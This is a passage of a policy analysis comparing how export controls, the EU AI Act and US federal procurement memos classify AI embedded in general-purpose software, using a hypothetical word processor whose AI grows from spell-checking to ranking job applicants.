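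When the US government proposed its version of the intrusion software controls in May 2015, security researchers sent in hundreds of objections. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes short code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the code with an explanation to the program's maker. If the maker is abroad, the explanation could count as an export of technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might have to wait for a license while criminals used the flaw. Companies that hire testers to attack their own networks, or whose security staff work in several countries, faced similar problems.

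Critics objected to the control's wording because repairing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. The United States pulled back to renegotiate, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members narrowed the text. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the changes in its 2021 rule. The members replaced a broad phrase about operating intrusion software with "command and control", which fits malicious tools better. They excluded technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also excluded products that only deliver basic software updates, because an updater also gets past a computer's protections and changes what the computer runs.

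The American rule appeared in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. It requires a license to export the listed tools to any country except Canada, unless an exception applies. A new exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports" covers most destinations, but DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) cautions that it depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it helps with only a narrow set of exports. Even so, the 2017 exclusions depend on why people share the information, which a key length or speed rating cannot measure.

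The words "specially designed" matter for general-purpose AI. A word processor whose model can explain how to attack a server is not specially designed for intrusion, however good the explanation. If somebody uses the same model in a product built to run attacks, that product could be subject to control.

### How well the comparison with AI holds up

These episodes are a limited guide to AI regulation. Governments tried to control a general technology, found that their rules covered a games console, and gave up, but they did so for a reason particular to exports. An export license is useful only if it keeps a product away from someone, and it fails once that person can get the product elsewhere. Duties to test or document AI don't depend on keeping it from anyone. A hospital can test a program that everyone else also owns, so wide availability is a much weaker reason to exempt AI from these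 duties.

Even for exports, the comparison depends on where the model runs. Nobody could recall encryption software once it was on millions of disks, and the same is true of an AI model that people have downloaded. But a developer can still cut off access to a model that runs only on its own computers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own noncitizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company shut the models off for everyone that evening.

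The government was apparently worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. Anthropic said the problem was narrow. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company objected that the order did not follow a transparent process grounded in technical facts. The government lifted the controls on June 30, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

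The order named two models and applied regardless of which products used them. A word processor that relied on either model would have lost access to it like every other user, whatever the program's primary function. Control was therefore not futile in the way it had been for PGP. But it was blunt, because the government wanted to exclude foreigners and Americans lost access as well.

The primary-function test transfers badly to AI because it relied on encryption only supporting the product's main function, which Note 4 made a condition. The encryption in a vending machine protects messages about how much soda is left, and a stronger key would not enable the machine to do anything else. If lawmakers applied the same condition to AI, version A of the word processor would pass, because correcting spelling is part of writing. Version B, which drafts letters, probably would as well. Version C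 would fail when someone used it to rank job applicants, because that does not support word processing, and version D would fail more plainly. Yet B and C may be the same software, so the supplier could not know in advance whether it would pass.

Other parts of the encryption rules would carry over to AI more easily. Officials considered a product's components and counted encryption that another company's software performed. An AI rule written that way would cover a model that a word processor calls over a network. In its current list, Global Affairs Canada states the general principle that officials consider information-security functions even when they are parts of other items. Note 4's requirement to give the authorities details on request would also help officials learn about AI inside products, but they would have to know that a product contains AI before asking about it.

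The rule about updates is attractive but harder to copy. Officials could tell from a key's length whether encryption had become stronger, but there is no single measure of whether a new model has made a word processor better at ranking applicants, and the supplier may not have tested it for that. GAO's complaints about MTOPS also apply in part to the compute thresholds that lawmakers have since set for some AI duties.

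Just as one proposal would have rated a computer by the most powerful machine it could become, a regulator could assess the word processor by everything its model can do, including functions the supplier has not advertised or has switched off. This would catch version C before any manager discovered it. It would also treat nearly every product with a general-purpose model as a hiring tool and a medical adviser, among other things, which is the burden the exemptions were meant to prevent. As with the computers of 2000, the supplier could also install a better model the following month.

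## 2021–2024: The EU AI Act is written around intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems mostly by the use their provider declares, and less by what else the underlying model could do. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The approach comes from EU product safety law, in which a manufacturer states what a toy or a lift is for and must show that it is safe for that use. It suits single-purpose software better than a word processor that can also rank job applicants, and lawmakers argued for much of three years about who should be responsible for such products.

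### The drafts of 2021 to 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people could oversee it. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. A company that sold a text generator without declaring a high-risk use would have had almost no duties. If a second company used the generator to build a hiring tool and sold the tool under its own name, that company would have been the provider.

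In November 2021, Slovenia chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. Slovenia's draft of the Act explicitly exempted general-purpose systems. Selling or using one would not by itself bring it under the Act, but anyone who gave it a purpose that the Act covered would become its provider.

The governments had changed course by May 2022, when France held the chair. The position they adopted that December applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone might use as a high-risk system, once the Commission had adapted the requirements in a separate act. A provider could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take steps to prevent more of it.

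OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the governments adopted this position. The European Parliament voted on its own version in June 2023 and focused more on the models themselves. It wanted developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build, to assess and reduce foreseeable risks regardless of which product used the model.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It has a chapter of duties for developers of general-purpose models. It omits the governments' rule that a general-purpose system must meet high-risk requirements if someone might use it for a high-risk purpose, along with the rule's good-faith condition. For a product such as a word processor, the strictest duties again depended on its intended purpose. Lawmakers did widen the rule for companies that change a system's purpose. Under the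 2021 proposal, such a company became the system's provider only if the system was already high-risk. The final law also covers a company whose change makes a system high-risk.

### Was the omission a loophole?

Those who wanted general-purpose AI in the Act argued that its developers select the training data and design the model, while companies that build on the model cannot inspect the data or retrain the model. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, made this case in an April 2023 brief that more than fifty experts and organizations signed. The institute objected in particular to letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. It called this a loophole that would leave smaller companies responsible for risks they could not reduce.

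The researchers Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos raised a more basic objection in early 2023. They argued that sorting systems by intended purpose assumes the provider has a purpose in mind, but the millions of users of a system like ChatGPT decide what it is for.

Software companies replied that risk comes from use. In September 2022, BSA, a trade group whose members include large software suppliers, organized a joint industry statement arguing that putting high-risk duties on general-purpose AI would abandon the Act's focus on risky uses. OpenAI told EU officials the same year that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not itself a high-risk system, though it had capabilities that others could use in one. These companies stood to save money if the duties fell on their customers. Still, some of the requirements are hard to meet without knowing how a system will be used. A provider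 cannot easily check that its data represent the people a system will judge if it doesn't know whether they are job applicants in Spain or asylum seekers in Finland.

Several scholars with no commercial stake agreed with part of this. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in early 2023 that the governments' text would force developers to assess every conceivable high-risk use of a model, an almost impossible task that only the largest companies could attempt. They wanted the high-risk duties to apply to particular uses, but also wanted some minimum duties for developers and an obligation to share information along the supply chain. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed to govern models only through codes of conduct, arguing that the risks lay in how people applied the models.

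The disagreement was largely about whether responsibility should fall on whoever knows how the model is used or whoever controls the model. An employer knows that it is ranking applicants but cannot change how the model does it, while the developer can change the model but does not know about that use. The final law gives both of them obligations. But the supplier of a word processor may neither know the use nor control the model, since it can license the model from one company and sell the program to another. It does control how it describes the product, and that description matters a great deal under the Act.

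### What counts as an intended purpose

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as what its provider means people to use it for, and in which context and conditions, according to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 3*. The evidence for that purpose is what the provider writes and says about the system. Tests showing that the software ranks people well don't count as evidence, nor do a customer's plans to use it that way.

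The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behavior or interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must account for such misuse when managing risks. But misuse alone does not make a system high-risk, so a provider that declares only harmless purposes need not plan for it under these rules.

The law defines a "general-purpose AI system" by capability, as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into something else. The assistant in version B of the word processor, which drafts letters and summarizes reports, probably fits this definition, but that does not make it high-risk.

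The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the Commission interprets these terms. The Commission published the draft on May 19, more than three months after the Act's deadline for final guidelines. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, it later extended the consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

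### Regulated products and listed uses

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can become high-risk through its role in a regulated product or through its own use.

The product route depends on the safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the safety law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI that stops a lift door from closing on someone could qualify, but a chatbot that recommends restaurants in the same lift would not.

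The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarified this distinction in July 2026 by amending the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the Omnibus, this excludes AI intended only for user assistance, convenience, automation or better performance, and putting AI into a regulated product does not by itself give the AI a safety function. However, the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property. If the restaurant chatbot could crash in a way that disabled the lift's alarm, it might count as a safety component even if it was intended only for convenience.

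An ordinary word processor is not an Annex I product, so its four versions would have to become high-risk through their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognizing faces;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, including public benefits and credit;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- courts and elections.

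Only the uses on the list count. For example, the Commission's draft leaves out an AI system that books office desks, even though it relates to employment. In hiring, the list covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, especially by placing targeted job advertisements, analyzing and filtering applications, or evaluating candidates. The Commission can add uses later, subject to conditions in the Act.

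A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person checks its output. The European Commission reasons in its draft that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This is nearly the opposite of the FDA's 1987 exemption for competent human intervention. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that scores applicants and names the top five is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because they use its ranking as a main input to their decision.

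### Exceptions for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) requires it to meet at least one of four conditions. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates or sorting documents into fixed categories;
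- improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as a drafted text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. Converting CVs into a searchable database can qualify, but labeling the CVs "useful" or "less useful" does not, because that is a judgment. Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions counts as preparation, but recommending a decision in a particular case is part of the assessment. An AI reviewer that replaces a human conclusion with a substantially different one does not count as improving it.

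The exceptions do not apply to systems that profile people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height does not necessarily count as profiling. Software that judges job applicants will usually lose the exceptions, however small its part in the decision, because predicting who would do a job well is profiling.

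A small difference in what a feature does can change whether it counts as high-risk. In an example from the European Commission, a system that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description falls under the exception for narrow tasks. If the system chooses the necessary qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. In a word processor, the difference could be as slight as the user typing "write an advertisement for an accountant" instead of supplying the requirements first.

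Assuming for now that the word processor's supplier intends customers to use it for hiring, the results for the four versions would be as follows.

Version A, the spelling checker, is unlikely to face strict requirements under the Act. If it only looks up words in a fixed list, it may not be an AI system, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. If it uses AI to correct a rejection letter that a manager has written, it improves finished human work.

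Version B could be either preparation or evaluation, depending on what it produces. Setting out an applicant's employment history in a table is probably preparation, but writing a profile of the applicant's strengths that determines who reaches the shortlist is evaluation.

Version C, which picks the best five of sixty applicants, closely matches the Commission's example of a high-risk ranking tool. It evaluates people, so it cannot qualify for the exceptions.

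Version D, the agent, takes several steps to fill a vacancy, and some of them would be harmless on their own. The European Commission exempts a tool that schedules interviews and one that sends personalized acknowledgments. But under its draft, linked components are assessed together if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person, and the draft mentions AI agents specifically. A supplier therefore couldn't avoid the rules by dividing version D into a file searcher, a ranker and a mail program.

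### Marking text that AI has written

The Act has another exception for editing, in its rules on AI-generated content. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, including general-purpose systems, to mark the output in a form that software can detect. This duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk, but not where the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning.

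The European Commission adopted its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* on July 20, 2026. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* reports that the guidelines count spelling and grammar correction as standard editing. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, editing qualifies only if it does not change the substance or meaning, and the guidelines also leave out translations, computer source code and short outputs such as captions.

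Version A is exempt, but Version B has to mark a letter that it drafts from a one-line request, because there was no earlier text to edit. Summaries are harder to classify because they are supposed to keep the meaning of the original, but turning forty pages into one substantially alters the user's material, so the supplier would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

The exemption depends on what the AI is doing at the time, so one program can contain both exempt and covered functions. A supplier that adds drafting to a spelling checker takes on the duty for the drafting alone, and can't avoid it by calling the whole product a word processor. This part of the Act therefore handles updates better than the high-risk rules do, but it achieves less. A hidden mark on the reasons version C gives for its ranking would show that AI had written them, but not whether the ranking was fair, and a rejected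 applicant may never receive the document.

### When the supplier forbids hiring

Suppose the supplier has never advertised a hiring tool and its terms of use forbid using its software for hiring, but a manager finds that version C ranks applicants well and uses it anyway.

Some suppliers had begun to write such restrictions by early 2025, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. Lawyers disagreed about whether they were necessary. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance thought a supplier could argue that allowing a use is different from designing a product for it, unless the supplier's own documents mentioned high-risk uses. Regulators, however, could treat a use the supplier's policy permitted as one it intended.

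The European Commission's draft takes a stricter view than Savova does. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Prohibiting them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concludes that this "effectively creates a presumption" that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many suppliers mention human resources or recruitment in their marketing.

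Under this reading, responsibility depends on everything the supplier publishes:

| How the supplier presents version C | Supplier's position | Position of an employer that ranks applicants with it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises it for hiring | Provider of a high-risk system | User of a high-risk system |
| Offers it for any office task, with no consistent limits | Provider of a high-risk system | User of a high-risk system |
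| Forbids hiring in its terms but shows it in advertisements | Provider of a high-risk system | User of a high-risk system |
| Forbids hiring clearly in all its materials | No high-risk duties | Possibly the provider |

The 2026 draft brings back something like a weaker version of the good-faith condition that the governments wanted in 2022. Under the 2022 text, an exclusion failed if the provider had reason to expect misuse. Under the draft, it can apparently stand even then, as long as the provider is consistent about the exclusion. Capability alone also does not make a system high-risk. According to a footnote, a system for evaluating companies' bids does not become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person.

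A court might reject the presumption. The Act's definition refers to the use the provider has specified, and a provider that has never mentioned hiring can argue that it hasn't specified that use. The Commission's best reply is that "any office task" specifies hiring, because offices hire people. That is convincing when a provider advertises an assistant that can do everything, but less so when it sells a tool for writing letters.

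In the last row of the table, the duties may pass to the employer. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways for another company to become the provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

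The original supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system.

It is unclear whether an employee who ignores the terms has changed the system's purpose. An employer could argue that the employee has only misused the system, because the supplier's documents define the intended purpose, the employee hasn't altered them, and the Act has its own term for uses that depart from them. But the provision lists users among those who can change a purpose, and users seldom publish instructions or sales material for software they have bought. If only new documentation counted as a change, the provision would rarely apply to them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

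Either answer leaves a gap. If the manager has misused the program, nobody has high-risk duties for the ranking. If the manager has changed the program's purpose, the employer is the provider and must manage risks, check data and prepare documentation for a system that its directors may not know about. CEE Legal Matters reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, calls the provision a potential "massive time bomb" for this reason. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The employer might first learn of the problem when a rejected applicant uses data protection law to ask how it made the decision.

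The employer would also struggle to comply. Normally the original supplier must help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But the supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The same prohibition that spares the supplier a provider's duties can therefore deprive the employer of the information it needs to carry them out. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies whose AI it uses. An employer might invoke it, but a supplier that has forbidden the use of its system for hiring has an obvious reason to refuse and to tell the employer to stop using it that way.

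It would be sensible for many employers to stop using the prohibited function and either buy a tool whose provider accepts the duties or have people read the sixty applications. The prohibition does some good if it leads employers to do this, but somebody has to read the terms first, and the supplier does not have to block the function or check whether customers are using it.

The employer must still comply with discrimination and data protection law, but those laws don't give it the test results and documentation that a provider must prepare before selling a high-risk hiring system.

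In 2026, lawmakers took a stricter approach to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and prohibited their sale. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A sentence in the terms of use would not be enough on its own. The European Parliament and Council list filters, refusal training and monitoring for abuse among the possible measures.

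A similar rule for hiring would require the word processor's supplier either to make version C refuse to rank applicants or to accept the high-risk duties. This rule would be harder to apply, because ranking documents is legitimate in most settings, whereas a provider can block an abusive image no matter who asks for it. A filter would have to distinguish sixty job applications from sixty poems in a competition, and a determined manager could try to get around it by removing the word "applicant" from the request.

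### What an update changes

Moving from version B to version C need not trigger a new classification. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the rules) did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. An ordinary word processor never had such an assessment. Its supplier can install a model that is far better at judging people, and the program keeps its legal category as long as its intended purpose stays the same.

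The supplier doesn't have to record why it thinks the program falls outside Annex III, either. Article 6(4) requires providers that rely on one of the exceptions for minor tasks to document their assessment, and the 2024 text also makes them register the system in an EU database. These duties don't apply to a supplier that says hiring was never an intended purpose, because it isn't relying on an exception. As a result, a simple tool for organizing CVs can leave more records than a word processor that ranks applicants.

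Version D is more likely to attract attention, because the supplier has to explain what the agent can do in a user's mail and files. If the new instructions use filling a vacancy as an example, hiring becomes an intended purpose. The supplier could choose a different example, such as planning a conference, but the Commission's draft would also require it either to exclude hiring consistently or to avoid presenting the agent as suitable for everything. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, is also preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

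Under a transitional rule, high-risk systems already on the market by a cutoff date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities also have a separate deadline. An older program that was always sold for ranking applicants could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules until an update added something like version D's ability to act by itself.

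## 2022–2025: US agencies exempt common commercial products from AI purchasing rules

While European lawmakers debated declared purposes, the US Congress exempted a type of product from its rules for federal AI purchases. The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill, requires the White House budget office to ensure that contracts for AI systems follow the government's AI policy. The Act defines an AI system as any software, tool or data system that runs wholly or partly on machine learning or another form of AI, whether AI is its main purpose or is integrated into another system. The definition excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and gives a word processor and a map navigation system as examples.

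Congress did not define "common" or "embedded", and the exclusion does not depend on what the AI does. By contrast, the 1997 purchasing regulation included a test of a machine's "principal function". Read literally, the 2022 Act exempts a word processor even if an agency uses it only for its AI. When the Act became law, ChatGPT had been available for less than a month, and the AI in most word processors corrected spelling and suggested the next few words.

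### Separate memos for using AI and buying it

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) carried out the Act through a series of memos, with separate ones for using AI and for buying it. The first, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, set rules for use but made only recommendations about purchasing. Six months later, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, set binding rules for purchasing.

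The Trump administration replaced both memos on April 3, 2025. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers the use of AI, and M-25-22 covers purchasing. In December 2025, another memo, M-26-04, added rules for buying language models.

| Memo | Date | Subject | Exempts common commercial products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | March 2024 | Using AI | No |
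| M-24-18 | September 2024 | Buying AI | Yes |
| M-25-21 | April 2025 | Using AI | Probably not |
| M-25-22 | April 2025 | Buying AI | Yes |
| M-26-04 | December 2025 | Buying language models | No |

The two memos on AI use apply to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI" but not to the rest of the system. An agency therefore has to consider the AI in a word processor but not the whole word processor.

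M-25-21 probably covers word processors with embedded AI. An agency might argue that it doesn't, because the memo's list of definitions quotes the Act's definition of an AI system in full, including the exclusion for common commercial products. The argument is weak, because the section on scope refers to "AI", not "AI systems", and the memo's separate definition of AI has no exception for commercial products. OMB adds that no system is too simple to qualify as AI, but it excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a spelling checker that looks words up in a list would not count.

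### The two-part test

In M-25-22, OMB repeats a test that it had first set out in M-24-18. To decide whether a product is exempt, an agency should assess two things:

- whether the product is on general sale, which rules out products that the public can't readily get and those that a supplier has specialized or customized for the agency;
- whether the AI is embedded in a product with "substantial non-AI purposes or functionalities", as opposed to one for which AI is "a primary purpose or functionality".

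OMB illustrates the test with word processors. An ordinary word processor that uses AI for "suggesting text or correcting spelling and grammar" would likely be exempt, but one that an agency uses primarily for its AI would likely be covered. In 2024, OMB also said that a customized version of a commercial word processor would likely be covered. The 2025 memo omits this example but keeps the language about customized products, so they are probably still covered.

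The second part of the test is hard to apply. A product can have substantial non-AI purposes and also have AI as one of its primary purposes. The test also refers to the product's purposes, while OMB's example refers to how people use it. If the exemption depends on use, two agencies could buy the same license and only one of them be exempt. A word processor could also lose its exemption during a contract if employees switched from typing text themselves to having its AI write it.

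OMB doesn't say how much use of the AI would be too much, or ask agencies to measure it. An agency buying a product for the first time has no record of use. It can judge use better when the contract comes up for renewal, and since September 30, 2025, M-25-22 has applied to options that extend older contracts as well as to new purchases.

### The four versions under the test

Version A of the word processor, which corrects spelling, matches OMB's example of an exempt product.

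Version B probably also qualifies. Drafting a whole letter goes further than suggesting text, but people also use the program to type, format and print documents, which are substantial non-AI purposes.

Version C gets the same result because the test does not depend on the consequences of what the AI does. The program is a widely sold word processor with many other uses, whether its AI finishes a sentence or ranks sixty job applicants. If an agency bought it specifically to rank applicants, OMB's example suggests the rules would cover it. In the running example, though, a manager discovers the ranking function after the purchase.

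Version D is the hardest to classify because whether the agency has to review the same software could depend on how the supplier sells the agent. If the ordinary license includes the agent, the product keeps its non-AI purposes and there is a good case for exempting it. If the agent is a separate subscription, the agency is buying something whose primary purpose is AI, and the exemption should not apply. The agency would also probably lose the exemption if it had the supplier adapt version D to its own personnel system, since the product would then be customized.

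### What an agency can skip

For a product that M-25-22 covers, an agency has several duties that it can skip for an exempt one. It must:

- bring together officials with relevant expertise, for example in security, privacy and civil rights;
- identify the uses it can reasonably foresee and make a first judgment about whether any is likely to be high-impact;
- test the product before choosing it, as far as practicable;
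- secure the right to monitor and evaluate the AI regularly during the contract;
- permanently forbid the supplier to train public or commercial AI on the agency's nonpublic data without explicit consent.

Federal privacy and information security rules still apply to an exempt word processor, because those rules don't depend on whether the software contains AI. But a security review is not designed to check whether a program ranks applicants fairly.

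The exemption also matters after the purchase, because suppliers can add AI to a product already under contract. In M-25-22, OMB advises agencies to consider requiring suppliers to notify them before adding "new AI enhancements, features, or components." Before the release, the agency should make sure it will comply with the rules for using AI. OMB also encourages contracts that require a supplier to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short.

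This advice would be useful to an agency whose word processor is about to change from version B to version C, but M-25-22 doesn't apply to that word processor. Nothing in the memo prompts the agency to ask for notice. The agency is still free to negotiate for it, and a supplier might agree because the federal government is a large customer.

The advice was firmer and broader in 2024. In M-24-18, OMB told purchasing officials that they should require notice of new AI features. It added the qualifiers "consider" and "where relevant" the next year. OMB offered the 2024 advice as a way to identify purchases that the memo covered, so an official could reasonably have required notice in any software contract. The 2025 version is in a list of terms for "contracts for AI systems and services", so it applies only after an agency has decided that a product is not exempt.

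### Rules that depend on use

M-25-21 gives agencies another chance to deal with version C, because the memo's strictest duties depend on how an agency uses AI. These duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, even if a person oversees that decision. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for certain kinds of decisions, including hiring and pre-employment screening. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

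An agency must test high-impact AI and assess its likely effects before using it, and somebody in the agency who did not help develop the AI has to review the assessment. After that, the agency must:

- monitor the AI for harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- let affected people appeal, when appropriate;
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

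Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were meeting these requirements. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI function but can keep the rest of the product. For example, it could stop managers from ranking applicants with version C but let them keep writing letters with it.

The requirements have two main exceptions. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work, and must publish a summary of the reasons. Small, temporary pilot projects are exempt if the officer approves them.

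An agency can do some of the testing without the supplier's help. OMB suggests sending requests to an AI service and observing the results. For version C, the agency could submit the same application under different names and see whether its rank changed. Those results could be out of date a week later if the supplier replaced the model. Agencies have to plan for new assessments after a "significant modification", which includes a change in functionality that makes earlier testing misleading. But an agency may not know that the model has changed unless the supplier tells it.

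The definition of high-impact AI matters when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a manager reads all sixty applications and looks at the ranking only to choose between two finalists. The ranking may have influenced the decision without being a principal basis for it. Under M-24-10, OMB presumed that AI affected people's rights if an agency used it to "control or significantly influence" employment decisions, which would probably include this case. Under M-25-21, AI must be a principal basis for the decision even to be presumed high-impact. A footnote in M-25-22 defines the term more narrowly still, as "the primary basis", which suggests that only one basis can count. M-25-21's wording should prevail because that memo imposes the duties.

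The earlier memo also required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them choose a human alternative. The practices in M-25-21 include neither requirement. Applicants can still appeal in some cases, but they are unlikely to appeal a ranking they don't know about.

### What the inventories record

An agency can apply the rules on high-impact AI only if it knows that somebody is using AI for a high-impact purpose, and the annual inventory is supposed to help it find out. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) already required agencies to report AI embedded in other software. The form included a question about whether a use relied only on off-the-shelf or free products, but it had no shorter procedure for common products.

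By 2025, OMB considered it "impracticable" to require a separate report for every use of off-the-shelf AI. It allowed agencies to report twenty common uses collectively, listing each one once no matter how many offices rely on it. The twenty include transcribing meetings, sorting incoming mail, writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, generating computer code, unlocking phones by face recognition and using "AI-assisted tools in word processors."

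Despite the exemption for common commercial products, OMB wrote that agencies' statutory obligations meant these uses "cannot be omitted entirely" from their AI inventories. The same Act can lead to different results for purchasing and reporting because its inventory requirement applies to uses of AI. An analyst quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, welcomed the choice of the term "use cases" over "projects" because it gave the government more flexibility.

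Agencies must still report any high-impact use individually, even if it also fits one of the twenty descriptions. If an agency used the word processor to fill a vacancy, its reports might look like this:

| Use | Form of report |
|---|---|
| Version A corrects the spelling in a job notice | Collective, if the checker uses AI |
| Version B writes the first draft of the notice | Collective |
| Version C ranks applicants, and the manager relies mainly on the ranking | Individual, as high-impact |
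| Version C ranks applicants, and the manager gives the ranking little weight | Unclear |
| Version D chooses candidates and writes to them | Individual, as high-impact |

The unclear case comes from a flaw in the list. Most of the twenty items describe a task, such as summarizing a report, but the item on word processors describes a product, so it can include any task the product performs. None of the other items covers ranking people, but an agency could plausibly report it as an AI-assisted tool in a word processor. However, OMB tells agencies to err on the side of inclusion when they are unsure.

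Individual entries give readers more information than collective reports do. They include the purpose of the AI and, in many cases, the supplier's name. For a high-impact use that is fully in operation, the agency also has to answer questions about testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals. In a collective report, the agency only certifies that the use exists. A small agency whose only AI was in its office software might publish a few lines from OMB's list, and a reader would learn that its word processor had AI tools but not what employees did with them.

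Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in their 2025 inventories and classified 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact. These totals are a poor guide to how much agencies use AI inside ordinary software. One collective entry could cover ten thousand employees drafting letters with version B, while a specialized program with three users might need its own entry. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't submit inventories. Because each agency classifies its own uses, the other 3,166 weren't necessarily harmless.

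In December 2023, GAO reported that fifteen of the twenty agencies it reviewed had submitted some incomplete or inaccurate data for the earlier inventories. That audit predates OMB's newer instructions. It mostly concerned mistakes in the entries agencies had made, so it gives little indication of how many embedded features they had missed.

Uses missing from an inventory are harder to detect. In M-25-21, OMB recognizes that AI can create risks when the people making a decision don't know how much it has influenced them. Those people may be the only ones who could report the use. A manager who thinks of version C as a quick way to sort a folder might not mention it when the agency compiles its inventory.

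### The arguments over the exemption

The government's best argument is that it can't judge the risk of a general tool without knowing how an agency will use it. OMB made this point in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), which responded to 208 public submissions on a draft of M-24-10. Some commenters wanted to combine AI reviews with FedRAMP, a program that checks the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. OMB declined because testing a text summarization tool for use on news articles is very different from testing it for use in reviewing applications for veterans' benefits.

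The same reasoning supports a light review when an agency buys a word processor, since its employees might use the summarizer for either task. It also requires a proper review when somebody starts using the program for benefits. How well the exemption works therefore depends on how much the agency knows about its employees' later use of the program.

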